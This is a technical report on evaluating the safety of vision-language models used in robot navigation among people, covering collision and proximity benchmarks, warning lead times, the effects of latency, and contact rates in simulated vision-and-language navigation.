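# Safety evaluation of vision-language models for robot navigation among people

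## How a vision-language model steers a robot, and what counts as safe

Robot navigation among people means moving a robot through hospitals, warehouses, sidewalks and homes without harming anyone or getting in their way. Most such robots rely on distance sensors, a map and a program that steers around whatever the sensors detect. Engineers have begun to add vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text, because a VLM can name the things in front of the robot and describe what they imply. But VLMs make mistakes, and they are slow for use on a moving robot. This report covers how to test the safety of robots that depend on them.

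A delivery robot is driving down a hospital corridor. A yellow wet floor sign stands near the left wall, a nurse is working at a cart farther along on the right, and a dry lane runs between them. The shortest way to the robot's goal cuts behind the sign, where the distance sensors detect no obstacles. This shortcut meets the standard of geometric safety, which means not touching obstacles, judged from distances alone. But it fails the standard of contextual safety, which means respecting what a scene means, because it takes the robot across wet tiles. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) also uses the example of a wet floor sign, which is an obstacle but also marks the floor around it as dangerous.

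Chen and Chandra (2026), in *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, point out that a controller with only geometric input receives the same information whether a person or a box occupies a given spot, so it has no basis for leaving the person more room. The robot could stay far from everything, but it would then take detours and lose time. Diligent Robotics (2026), whose robot Moxi has worked in more than 25 hospitals, acknowledges that the first generation "often had to move conservatively" in crowded hallways, though it does not mention a VLM in either generation. Engineers want a VLM to help the robot be more cautious around some things than others.

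### Three jobs for the model

A VLM can do three quite different jobs in a robot, and each needs its own test.

A VLM can choose the robot's movement, as in the sidewalk robot that Peng, He and colleagues (2026) built in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*. Several times a second, a conventional planner trained to avoid nearby obstacles and stay within the robot's physical limits generates 64 candidate paths. Software draws the best-scoring candidates onto the camera image as numbered coloured lines, and the VLM returns one of the numbers or an instruction to stop. Other designs give the model more control. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (Bae, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which the VLM writes a short program that sets clearance and speed. It also describes vision-language-action models, which are closely related to VLMs but output control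 actions directly. In less direct arrangements, the VLM's output only biases a planner's search or its cost map. *From Language to Logic* (2026) criticises such systems for leaving safety implicit in those costs, with no formal guarantee that the robot will follow a rule.

Vision-and-language navigation, in which a robot follows a written route instruction using camera images, also belongs here. *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture* (Kulkarni, Katragadda and colleagues, 2026) surrounds the model with a separate layer that guarantees, under stated assumptions, that the robot will not collide. This guarantee covers geometric safety, so a robot with no other safeguard could still take the shortcut behind the sign.

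A test of this first job has to record the robot's path, including whether it reached the goal, whether it touched anything, how much room it left and how fast it passed. Because speed and distance matter jointly, Bae and colleagues divide the robot's speed by its distance from the obstacle at each moment. At half a metre per second, the result is 0.25 when a child is two metres away and 2.5 when the child is twenty centimetres away.

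The second job is to supply rules to a safety filter. A separate program, the nominal controller, proposes a movement toward the goal, and the filter changes or blocks the proposal if it would break a rule. In CORE, the system of Ravichandran and colleagues, the VLM infers from the camera image which areas are off limits. In Chen and Chandra's system, the VLM returns a single number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the robot should yield to whatever is in view, and that number sets how strict the filter is. The tester needs to check whether the filter stops bad proposals and leaves good ones alone. When it fails, the tester also needs to know which part failed, because a wrong rule needs a different fix from a correct rule applied in the wrong place.

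Third, the VLM can detect danger while other software drives the robot. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026), VLMs label each moment of a robot's run as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests a narrower task, in which the model uses a short clip to identify whether the robot's body is touching the surroundings, touching a person or neither. In a second version, the model predicts whether a collision is about to happen. Commercial software already does something similar. A Google model now analyses images from the four-legged robot Spot and can detect hazards such as spills, according to *Boston Dynamics integrates Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics model into Spot inspection platform*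 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026).

A monitor needs to produce the correct label at the right time. Farooq and colleagues sort warnings into actionable, too early, too late and missed, because a correct warning is useless if it arrives after the last chance to brake.

### From camera image to wheel command

Delay and error are easiest to locate by following one image through a robot of the second type, the type with a safety filter.

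The camera provides a colour image and an estimate of the distance to each point in it. The VLM receives the image with a text prompt about safety and returns a rule, such as to avoid the area around a wet floor sign. The next step, grounding, turns the rule into a region of physical space. A segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to the sign, software expands the marked area to include the floor around it, and the distance estimates place that area on a floor map. Meanwhile, the nominal controller proposes a velocity. The filter checks this velocity against the map and outputs the closest one that the rules permit, which the robot's drive converts into wheel speeds.

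Many filters carry out this last check with a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive where the robot is allowed to be and zero at the edge of the forbidden area. In Chen and Chandra's version, *h* = *d*² − *R*², where *d* is the distance between the centres of the robot and the obstacle, and *R* is the sum of their radii plus some padding. The filter allows only velocities for which *h* falls no faster than *αh* per second. For a robot heading straight at the sign, the top speed is therefore *α*(*d*² − *R*²)/(2*d*). If *R* is one metre and *α* is 1, the robot may approach at up to 0.75 metres per second from two metres away and 0.18 metres per second from 1.2 metres away, and it must stop at one metre. The VLM's caution score adjusts *α*, and halving *α* halves these speeds.

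The calculation is exact only relative to the map. If the VLM leaves out the sign, the map contains no forbidden area around it, and the filter, working correctly, will let the robot drive over the wet tiles. The VLM can also invent a rule. Segmentation can pick out the wrong object, and a poor distance estimate can put the right region half a metre out of place or put an obstacle in an empty lane.

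The VLM also adds delay. In CORE, the VLM takes 4.4 seconds on average, grounding 0.75 seconds and enforcement 0.04 seconds, while the controller works in steps of 0.1 seconds. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second covers about 2.5 metres between the image and the resulting rule. *LISN* (2025), on a robot that follows social instructions, reports a similar gap, with about 7 seconds for the VLM and 0.005 seconds for the local controller.

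Designers handle the VLM's delay in two basic ways. The robot can halt while the VLM computes. One version of *TIC-VLA* (2026) does this, moving for half a second on each answer before halting again, so its information is always fresh but its progress is jerky. The robot can also keep moving on an old answer, as the default version of *TIC-VLA* does with answers about two seconds old. A nurse may have stepped into the lane since the VLM saw the scene, so designers limit an old answer's influence. Peng and colleagues add the VLM's choice to the planner's own scores with a weight that decays exponentially with the answer's age, typically with a time constant of three to five seconds. Chen and Chandra cap *α* according to current distance and speed, so that a late or mistaken answer cannot make the robot act more boldly than those allow.

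### Misses, false alarms and the robot that never moves

Each of these faults leads to either a miss or a false alarm. A miss is a danger that the system fails to recognise or prevent, such as the wet floor behind the sign. A false alarm is a warning or a stop when there is no danger, as when the robot brakes for a dry, empty lane.

A near miss is a close approach that does not end in contact. Near misses are hard test cases because they look much like the start of a collision. Wang and colleagues include clips in which the robot and a person come within 1.5 metres of each other but do not touch during the period that the warning covers. They define the false-alarm rate as the share of these clips on which the model warns of a collision, though a nurse might welcome some of those warnings. The rate also covers only close encounters, and the same monitor could behave quite differently in an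 empty corridor.

Designers can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. A robot that stops at the faintest sign of danger will miss few hazards but arrive late. Roboticists knew about the extreme case long before VLMs. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes the "freezing" robot, whose overcautious predictions of where pedestrians might go together block every path through the crowd.

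A robot that never leaves its charging dock hits nobody and crosses no wet floor, so a test that counts only violations would rank it first even though it is useless. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot arms, describes such apparent safety as "bought by inaction". One remedy is to give credit only for runs that are both successful and safe. *SafeStage* (2026), also on robot arms, uses the average of *S*(1 − *V*) as its main score, where *S* is 1 if the robot completes its task and *V* is 1 if it breaks the safety rule, so a robot that stays parked scores zero.

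Scoring a robot on whether it arrives safely works as long as the goal itself is acceptable. If the goal lies behind a line of cones, the robot should not go there, but it would earn no credit for staying away. A test of a safety filter therefore needs both safe and unsafe tasks. In a safe task, the proposed movement is acceptable, and the filter succeeds if it lets the robot finish. In an unsafe task, the proposed movement would break a safety rule, and the filter succeeds if it prevents the movement.

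The two results must also be reported separately. A trial is one run of one task from one starting position. If a tester runs ten trials of each kind, the parked robot passes all ten unsafe trials and fails all ten safe ones. A robot that ignores signs and cones does the reverse. Both score 50 per cent overall, even though they have opposite faults.

### Offline and closed-loop tests

An offline test uses recorded or pre-rendered material, and the model's answer does not move the robot. In a closed-loop test, the system's output moves the robot, which changes what its camera records next.

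If the robot in the corridor steers ten centimetres too far to the left in an offline test, the next frame still comes from the original recording, so the error has no effect on what the model sees. In a closed-loop test, the next image comes from the robot's new position, where the cart may now hide the nurse, and the model bases its next decision on that image. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) warns that errors which look minor offline can compound in this way until the vehicle collides. Research on self-driving cars has dealt with this problem for longer than research on indoor robots. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), which uses a driving benchmark, also identifies the weakness of replay as never exposing the model to the consequences of its own actions.

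*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives further reasons why offline and closed-loop scores can disagree. Offline scoring often penalises a valid alternative, such as passing the nurse's cart on the opposite side from the driver in the recording. People in a recording also do not step aside or hesitate when the robot does something new. Closed-loop scores are imperfect too, because they depend on details of the controller, the simulator's physics and chance.

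Offline tests are still worth running because they are cheap, endanger nobody, and give every model the same images. They suit a monitor better than a model that chooses movements, because a recording is enough to judge whether a robot is about to hit a table. But the study by Farooq and colleagues replays recorded runs, so the monitor's warnings cannot alter the robot's motion. This design can establish that a warning came two seconds before the danger, but only a closed-loop test can show whether the robot would have stopped in time or whether repeated false alarms would have frozen it in the corridor.

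A closed-loop simulation can still hide the model's delay because, as *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) notes, a simulator can pause while the model computes, unlike the real world. A simulated robot with a VLM that takes five seconds to answer may therefore perform as though the answers were instantaneous, unless the tester adds the delay. Peng and colleagues start with recorded sidewalk images, then use a simulation with artificial delays, and finish with a physical robot on a campus.

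The wider body of evidence runs in a similar direction, from recordings toward robots in service:

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Recorded images and video | Whether the VLM's answer matches the correct one |
| Simulated routes | How often a robot collides when its own output moves it |
| Paired safe and unsafe tasks | Whether a filter stops the wrong movements and permits the right ones |
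| Pairs of scenes that differ in one hazard | Whether the hazard itself changes the system's response |
| Mathematical bounds | How high the risk can be if the assumptions hold |
| Trials with physical robots | Whether performance survives real sensors, real delay and real people |
| Statistics on the number of trials | How far a success rate could differ from the true one |
| Accident records and required tests | What goes wrong in service, and what regulators demand beforehand |

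## Tests on images and recorded video

To score a VLM on recorded images, a tester needs the correct answer for each one. A simulator can log the exact moment when the robot touches a table, and with a physical robot, a laser scanner or motion-capture system can measure how close a person came. Whether a pedestrian is giving way to the robot is partly a matter of opinion, so the tester has to ask people, who often disagree. Most tests in this section use models from 2024 to early 2026. VLMs have improved since then, so the model's age matters when interpreting each score.

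### Contact and near misses

Wang and colleagues built TouchSafeBench, a benchmark of simulated clips, to test whether a VLM can tell when a robot is touching something or is about to. They put a simulated Spot robot and a simulated person into 49 indoor scenes. In half of the episodes, the robot follows the person while keeping its distance, and in the other half, both move objects around a shared space. They ran each task in each scene with ten random variations and three versions of the person, which made 2,940 episodes. At every step, the simulator records whether the robot is touching the person, the furniture or the walls.

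They drew 450 clips from these episodes for each of the two tasks, present contact and imminent contact, with 150 clips for each of the three answers (surroundings, person or neither). Each clip consists of images from three moments. Contact with furniture or walls counts as imminent if it is about a second away or less. For contact with people, the images come from between 0.17 and 0.67 seconds beforehand. Even a correct warning from a VLM as slow as CORE's would come after the impact. The task therefore measures what a model can detect in the images, not whether it is fast enough to brake a robot.

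Wang and colleagues report their results as Macro-F1, a score that accounts for both misses and false alarms. For the label "touching a person", precision *P* is the share of the model's "touching a person" answers that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of real collisions with a person that it labels correctly. The F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all labels, so each label counts equally. A model that called every clip safe would have a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 33 per cent on the safe clips, for an F1 of 50 per cent. Its F1 on both kinds of collision would be zero, so its Macro-F1 would be 16.7 per cent.

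The models were GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and two from Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. Google trained the last of these for spatial and physical reasoning in robotics. The highest score for present contact was 56.2, by GPT-5.5 with four camera views. The highest for imminent contact was 51.2, by Gemini 3.1 Pro with two views of depth images that show distance as colour. One human expert labelled the same clips. With ordinary colour images, the scores and false-alarm rates were as follows:

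| | Present contact, two / four cameras (Macro-F1) | Imminent contact, two / four cameras (Macro-F1) | False alarms on near misses, two / four cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.9 / 56.2 | 41.1 / 47.5 | 77.3% / 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.8 / 51.2 | 48.0 / 48.9 | 64.0% / 70.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 49.6 / 46.3 | 42.3 / 40.8 | 34.0% / 34.0% |
| Human expert | 58.3 / 74.1 | 59.9 / 75.3 | 46.9% / 22.2% |

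Part of the models' difficulty comes from the limited camera views. One camera is on the robot's arm and the other is on the person's head, and neither shows the robot's whole body. With only these views, the expert scored about 58 on present contact, seven points above GPT-5.5. Adding two external cameras raised the expert's scores by more than 15 points on each task, while no model gained more than 6.4. Practice may explain some of the expert's larger gain, since the expert worked through the two sets in a fixed order.

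The false-alarm rates would be a serious problem on a working robot. One that braked whenever GPT-5.5 warned of a collision would brake in about three quarters of these harmless near misses. Gemini Robotics-ER gave fewer false alarms than the expert with the same two cameras, but it also did worse on the real dangers. Its F1 for imminent collisions with a person was 42.3, against 53.3 for GPT-5.5 and 69.0 for the expert. When it received only an overhead map of the movements, its false alarms fell to 6 per cent, but its F1 for imminent collisions with furniture and walls fell to 8.5. A low false-alarm rate therefore doesn't show that a model detects real dangers well. The rates are also imprecise because the benchmark has only 50 near misses for this task, so Wang and colleagues disregard differences of less than about 20 points.

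Collisions with the surroundings, such as furniture and walls, were the hardest part of the benchmark for every model. On average across models and image types, they recognised 39 per cent of present collisions with a person but only 21 per cent of those with the surroundings, where random guessing would get 33 per cent. For imminent collisions, the figures were 57 and 34 per cent. In about half of the errors on imminent collisions with the surroundings, the model predicted a collision with the person instead. In some clips, a wall filled the arm camera's view, and the model answered that the robot was not touching anything because its body was farther back. In others, the model counted contact only if surfaces visibly overlapped or bent, which these cameras cannot show.

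The models' weakness in recognising present contact with the surroundings probably doesn't matter much, because a bumper switch can detect that a robot has hit a table and costs far less than a VLM. With two cameras, the human expert was no better than GPT-5.5 at recognising this kind of contact. The weakness in predicting such collisions is more worrying, although ordinary distance sensors are good at detecting walls. All of the collisions with the surroundings come from runs in which the robot follows the person, because in the other runs it uses a navigation program that avoids them.

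Wang and colleagues also tested whether a better prompt would improve GPT-5.5's accuracy. The best of three alternatives raised it by 3.3 points, which is within the range of chance. Two runs with an identical prompt gave different answers on about one clip in ten.

### Judging distance and direction

A model might make errors on simulated images that it would not make on real ones. To test this, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 clips from real indoor recordings of people walking near a mobile robot. Nobody in the recordings touched the robot, so the task was to judge whether the robot and a person were within a metre of each other, or soon would be. A motion-capture system had measured the true distances.

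On 50 clips, half of which showed a distance under one metre, the model was right 52 per cent of the time, no better than chance. It also raised a false alarm on 10 of the 12 near misses. It did better at predicting an approach, with 66 per cent correct and false alarms on 4 of 12 near misses, perhaps because those images were half a second apart and showed more movement.

The prompt required the model to state its distance estimates, so Wang and colleagues could trace its errors. In 49 of the 50 clips on present distance, the model's answer followed correctly from its estimates. But the estimates correlated poorly with the measured distances, at 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The true distance was more than two metres in 20 of the frames, and in six of those the model estimated less than one metre. A distance sensor might fix this, but a stricter safety rule would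 not, because the model already applied the rule it had.

The replication is small, and its accuracy figures could be off by 14 points either way. Its camera was also on a participant's head, whereas a monitor would normally use a camera on the robot. In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026) used 1,243 images from a robot's own camera. They sorted the images into four levels of danger according to how near the closest person was. The levels ranged from no risk to a collision or discomfort that the robot could avoid only by acting at once. They judged the distances by eye rather than measuring them, so some of the labels may be wrong.

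The three open models have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They are small enough to run on local hardware, but much weaker than GPT-5.5. All three scored between 0.21 and 0.24 on a version of F1 that weights each label by how common it is, while random guessing scores 0.25. Guessing would also find a quarter of the most dangerous images, but InternVL found 3 per cent, SmolVLM 2 per cent and Qwen 40 per cent. Further training on 200 images, together with a longer prompt, raised Qwen's figure to 79 per cent, but its precision was very low because it also put many less dangerous images in that category.

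Rudas and Kuzmenko also had each model draw a box around the person who posed the risk. They measured overlap with the correct box by dividing the area the two boxes shared by the total area they covered. Average overlap was 0.20 when the danger label was right and 0.22 when it was wrong, so a correct label did not indicate that the model had found the right person. This might be tolerable for a monitor that only sounds an alarm, but not for a safety filter, which needs the person's position.

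Models also often misjudge the direction of movement. *Before We Trust Them* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models five frames from a short walk or drive through a building or a street and asked whether the camera turned left or right. Most scored between 40 and 60 per cent, and many answered "right" whatever the frames showed. GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored highest with 64 per cent. It scored 92 per cent when choosing which of two images belonged in a gap in the sequence, so it could apparently recognise which view fitted without working out which way the camera had turned.

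### Recordings in which most frames are safe

In TouchSafeBench every answer is equally common, but a robot in a real corridor is in no danger most of the time. Farooq and colleagues kept this imbalance. They used 25 recordings of physical robots, containing 34,912 frames in total: 15 from a robot moving among people indoors, seven from a robot in outdoor crowds, and three from an indoor robot made by PAL Robotics.

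Distance and contact sensors supplied the correct labels. In the outdoor recordings, a frame is unsafe if the nearest person or obstacle is within half a metre, potentially unsafe up to 1.2 metres, and safe beyond that. The limits differ somewhat for the other two robots. In total, 24,996 frames are safe, 8,497 are potentially unsafe and 1,419 are unsafe.

The three models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, are open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each received the most recent frames, from 2 to 32 in steps of two, either alone or with the robot's speed and laser distances. Three models, 16 history lengths and two input types make 96 configurations.

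The best configuration, Qwen with 28 frames and no sensor data, labelled 73.4 per cent of frames correctly. This is only slightly better than a program that always answers "safe", which would be right on 24,996 of 34,912 frames, or 71.6 per cent. Every configuration of InternVL and LLaVA did worse than that program.

Accuracy is a bad measure because it rewards a model for not giving warnings. The program that always answers "safe" has a Macro-F1 of only 27.8, while the best configuration reached 44.9, so the models extracted some information from the images. Most of the gain came from the middle label, "potentially unsafe". Qwen with 32 frames recognised 31 per cent of these frames from images alone, and 50 per cent when it also received speed and laser distances. This fits the idea that a sensor can make up for some of a VLM's weakness at judging distance, although the extra data did not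 help all three models consistently.

No model configuration recognised more than about 15 of the 1,419 unsafe frames (1.06 per cent). Farooq and colleagues suggest that this may be because images from the moment of near-contact are blurred or something blocks the view.

The wording of the prompt may be just as important. It described an unsafe state as contact, collision, extreme proximity or an immediate collision that the robot cannot avoid. It left out the distance limits because they would have revealed how the frames were labelled. A frame with a person standing 45 centimetres from a slow robot is "unsafe" according to the sensors, but someone who had read only the prompt could reasonably call it "potentially unsafe". The models may therefore have recognised some danger in the other frames, but at 1.06 per cent, a robot that braked only on the answer "unsafe" would hardly ever brake.

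### Warnings that leave time to brake

A robot could instead brake on the answer "potentially unsafe", which is how Farooq and colleagues define a warning. They then work out whether each warning came at a useful time. The lead time is the time between the warning and the start of the unsafe event. The least that will do is

required lead time = reaction time + *v*/*a* + margin,

where *v* is the robot's speed when it begins to brake and *a* is how quickly it loses speed, so that *v*/*a* is the time it takes to stop.

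Suppose the delivery robot is moving toward the nurse at 1 metre per second and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second. It needs half a second to stop. With half a second for reaction and half a second as a margin, the required lead time is 1.5 seconds. (These values are only an illustration.)

The test also limits how early a warning can come, because otherwise a monitor that warned of everything would always succeed. Farooq and colleagues set an allowance of one to five seconds before the required time. With a two-second allowance, a warning in the example is actionable if it comes between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds before the event. A warning six seconds before the event would be too early, and one a second before it would be too late. If the warning comes after the event has begun, or never comes, the event counts as missed.

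The required lead time must also include the time the VLM takes to answer. Adding CORE's average of 4.4 seconds raises the lead time in the example from 1.5 to 5.9 seconds. At one metre per second, the model would have to detect the danger from almost six metres away.

The recordings contain 86 unsafe events. Farooq and colleagues applied the formula to 24 configurations, which they had chosen for their results on the labelling task. Four of them did as follows with the most generous allowance of five seconds:

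| Configuration | Actionable | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 frames, images only | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 frames, images only | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen, 6 frames, with sensor data | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |
| Qwen, 32 frames, with sensor data | 14 | 42 | 10 | 20 |

InternVL with six frames warned before 84 of the 86 events, or 98 per cent. But no configuration gave an actionable warning for more than 19 events, or 22 per cent, and the maximum was nine with an allowance of one second. The models usually erred by warning too early. Labelling accuracy was a poor guide to how well a model warned, since Qwen labelled frames more accurately overall but missed more events.

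The 98 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because a monitor that answered "potentially unsafe" on every frame would reach 100 per cent. The analysis also covers only the run-up to unsafe events, so it doesn't count false alarms during the rest of the recordings. The accuracy figures give a rough lower bound on false alarms. This configuration of InternVL mislabelled 45.7 per cent of all frames, but only 28.4 per cent of frames are anything other than safe. Even if it got every one of those wrong, it must also have labelled at least 24 per cent of the safe frames as potentially unsafe or unsafe. A robot that stopped for each of these false alarms would spend much of its time stopped unnecessarily.

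Slowing down might be a better response than stopping. A warning six seconds ahead is of little use to a robot that can only make an emergency stop, but it could help one that can slow down and look again. The formula is the same for both robots, so it probably understates how much the models could help a robot that can slow down.

A designer might also want the robot to act only on confident warnings. That could work with Qwen, which was more confident on average when it was right. InternVL gave the most actionable warnings but is less suitable for this, because when it was given only images, its confidence tended to be higher on wrong answers than on right ones. This tendency was strong with 26 or more frames.

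### Reading people, and choosing in an emergency

To move safely among people, a robot has to keep a certain distance from them and also work out who is about to cross its path and who is stepping aside. No sensor measures this second part, so *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used human opinion as the standard. Its 60 short scenes came from recordings of robots that people had steered by remote control through a university campus, and had almost seven pedestrians each on average. At least five people answered multiple-choice questions about each scene, 4,968 questions in all. The questions covered where each pedestrian was, how they moved, and whether and how they were interacting with the robot.

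A model's score is its probability of agreement, which is the share of respondents who gave the same answer as the model, averaged over the questions. If three of five people say that a pedestrian is yielding and the model agrees with them, it scores 0.6 for that question. Because people often disagree, the highest possible score is 0.74, which comes from always picking the most popular answer. The average respondent scored 0.60 when compared with the others.

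OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, scored highest of the five models at 0.62, slightly above the average person. Gemini 2.5 scored 0.54, lower than the older Gemini 2.0 at 0.58. A short set of handwritten rules that used the pedestrians' estimated positions scored 0.64. The rules had the advantage of working directly from coordinates, although the models received an overhead view with the same positions marked on it. A robot that already tracks pedestrians can therefore answer most of these questions without a VLM, at least as well and much faster.

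The models compared best with people on questions about social interaction, where o4-mini scored 0.66 and the average person scored 0.62. On questions about positions in a single frame, the best model only matched the average person at 0.56, and both were far below the 0.71 for the most popular answer. The pattern is similar in TouchSafeBench, where the models noticed the person but misjudged the geometry.

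Han and colleagues tested whether a model puts a person's safety ahead of another goal. The test uses no images, only a text that describes a fire in a building and what lies in each of four directions. The model has to choose a direction. In the harder version, the person also mentions important thesis materials elsewhere in the building.

Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the exit in 67 of 100 runs of this harder version. In 32 runs it sent the person to the professor's office for the documents, and in one run to a server room that was not in the text. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the exit all 100 times, as did GPT-5. GPT-4o chose it 98 times, and Llama-3-8b, a small open model, chose it 46 times.

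Sending someone back into a burning building for a thesis is an alarming error, and the result shows that a newer model can be worse than its predecessor. It is hard to say how far this result generalises, because all 100 runs used the same text and so measure how consistently a model answers that one question. If the fire were described differently, Gemini 2.0 Flash might do badly and Gemini 2.5 Flash might do well. A robot's designer would have learned more from one run on each of 100 different emergencies.

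### Newer models

None of these tests includes the leading models of late 2026. Two benchmarks from November 2026 give some idea of how much may have changed, though neither involves a moving robot.

*FlowBench* (2026), which tests whether a model can work out how a movement changes the layout of a scene, suggests that the newest models are much better at judging how near things are. On questions such as how many objects are near, GPT-6 Astra was right 85.6 per cent of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 80.6 per cent and people 71.3 per cent. On questions such as which object is closer, GPT-6 Astra was right 94.2 per cent of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 89.5 per cent and people 87.2 per cent. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only approximate. But if GPT-5.5's main weakness was estimating distance, these results give good reason to expect its successors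 to do better on TouchSafeBench.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) consists of 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, and the best of eight models answered only 65.6 per cent of them correctly within three tries. Even that figure overstates how useful the model would be as a monitor for a robot, because if a monitor gives three different answers, the robot cannot tell which one is right.

FlowBench also does not test what made TouchSafeBench hard, which is relating what the camera sees to the size and shape of a robot that is mostly out of view. A collision monitor has to do this, but FlowBench's questions are about the arrangement of objects. A model could answer them very well and still fail to detect that the robot's rear corner is about to hit a door frame. Running the newer models on TouchSafeBench would be the simplest way to find out whether they can detect such collisions, since its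 clips and labels are public.

The other scores have also aged. However, a robot with a poor network connection, or one that has to react quickly, may have to run a small model on board even when a far better one exists in a data centre. For such a robot, the results for small open models from Farooq and colleagues and from Rudas and Kuzmenko may be more relevant than those of GPT-6 Astra. Small models also improve, though, and both studies used Qwen models from the 2.5 generation.

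### What stays fixed when the robot does not react

The main strength of these tests is that a tester can change one thing and leave everything else alone. Wang and colleagues could add two cameras to the same collision, and Farooq and colleagues could add laser distances to the same frames. Neither comparison would be as clean on a moving robot, because each change would send the robot down a different path. Recordings also let a tester separate a perceptual error from a bad decision, as with GPT-5.5's distance estimates. For the same reason, a test on still images usefully supplements a test of a whole system. Ravichandran and colleagues ran such an image test for CORE, using 100 images.

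Recordings of real robots contain few serious accidents because the people who made them were trying to avoid accidents. The real recordings that Wang and colleagues used include no contact, and an unsafe frame in Farooq and colleagues' real recordings usually means that something came close. Simulation can produce any number of collisions, but simulated people may not move or react as real people do.

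A recording also fixes the time of the danger, which a good monitor would change. In the delivery robot example, a warning 1.3 seconds before the event is too late because the robot needs 1.5 seconds of warning. Suppose the monitor had also given a warning six seconds before the event, and the robot had slowed to half a metre per second. The robot would then have needed only 1.25 seconds of warning, and it would have reached the nurse later, if at all. In the replay, the robot drives on at full speed and the early warning counts as a failure. If the robot had responded to the early warning, the event might have been prevented.

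A false alarm could also do more harm than the replay shows. If it stops the robot in a corridor, people may squeeze past, which creates dangers that the original recording doesn't contain.

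## Counting collisions on simulated routes

TouchSafeBench tests whether a model recognises a collision in a clip. In a closed-loop simulation, the model's own actions can cause collisions, and the simulator can log each contact. Researchers in vision-and-language navigation have run such simulations for years, but their standard scores don't count these contacts.

### Scores that ignore contact

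In a typical test, a simulated robot starts in a scanned building with an instruction such as "go downstairs, turn left and stop by the kitchen table". The program that steers the robot, called an agent, repeatedly chooses to move forward 25 centimetres, turn or stop. The trial succeeds if the agent stops within three metres of the goal, measured along the shortest walkable path.

The other common score adds efficiency. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL. For each trial it is

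*S* × *ℓ* / max(*p*, *ℓ*),

where *S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *ℓ* is the length of the shortest path and *p* is the length of the path the robot took. The final score is the average over all trials. Suppose the shortest path to the delivery robot's goal is 20 metres. A robot that leaves plenty of room around the nurse's cart and drives 25 metres scores 0.8. A robot that scrapes along the cart and drives 20 metres scores 1.

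Anderson and colleagues suggested counting contacts with obstacles, but only as one of several optional extras. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that SPL rewards tight turns around obstacles, which may make contact more likely. Training can also make contact more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) reports that most simulated training routes come from shortest-path planners and run close to obstacles, so agents learn little from them about safety margins. In most of these route datasets, nothing in the building moves.

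Scores that left out collisions made sense at first, because early agents jumped between fixed viewpoints in a building and could not hit anything on the way. When researchers switched to robots that move in small steps, they kept the old scores. Some recent work counts collisions, including *TANGO* (2026), which tests a humanoid robot in cluttered rooms.

### Six agents with and without sliding

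*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, October 2026) introduced VLN-SAFE, a benchmark that measures how often successful trials include contact. The study tested six published agents, without retraining them, on 1,839 routes in buildings that were not in the training data. Seq2Seq and CMA are simple neural networks from 2020. ETPNav and ETP-R1 build a map of places as they go and use it to plan. StreamVLN and OmniNav are vision-language-action models.

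The simulator, Habitat, has a map of the floor area where the robot's body fits. If a forward step would end outside this area, Habitat either moves the robot along the edge of the obstacle (sliding on) or rejects the step and leaves the robot roughly where it was (sliding off). Pham and colleagues ran every agent on every route under both settings. Under either setting, a forward step counts as a contact if the edge of the mapped area shortens it.

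Their main measure is the share of successes that include contact:

successful trials with at least one contact / all successful trials.

| | Success, sliding on / off | Successes that include contact, sliding on / off |
|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% / 31.4% | 56.8% / 48.4% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% / 50.5% | 41.7% / 42.3% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% / 41.5% | 40.2% / 31.8% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% / 27.7% | 38.5% / 17.6% |
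| CMA | 30.2% / 12.1% | 40.9% / 23.3% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% / 10.4% | 41.5% / 20.9% |

With sliding on, the usual setting in this field, 38.5 to 56.8 per cent of successes included contact. Turning sliding off lowered the success rate by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points.

OmniNav had the highest success rate with sliding on and the largest drop with sliding off. With sliding on, it reached the goal on 67.5 per cent of the 1,839 routes, or about 1,241. About 705 of those trials included contact, and the other 536 had none. With sliding off, it reached the goal on about 577 routes, 298 of them without contact. The share of trials in which it got stuck, pushing forward at least five times in a row without moving, rose from 5.3 to 70.5 per cent.

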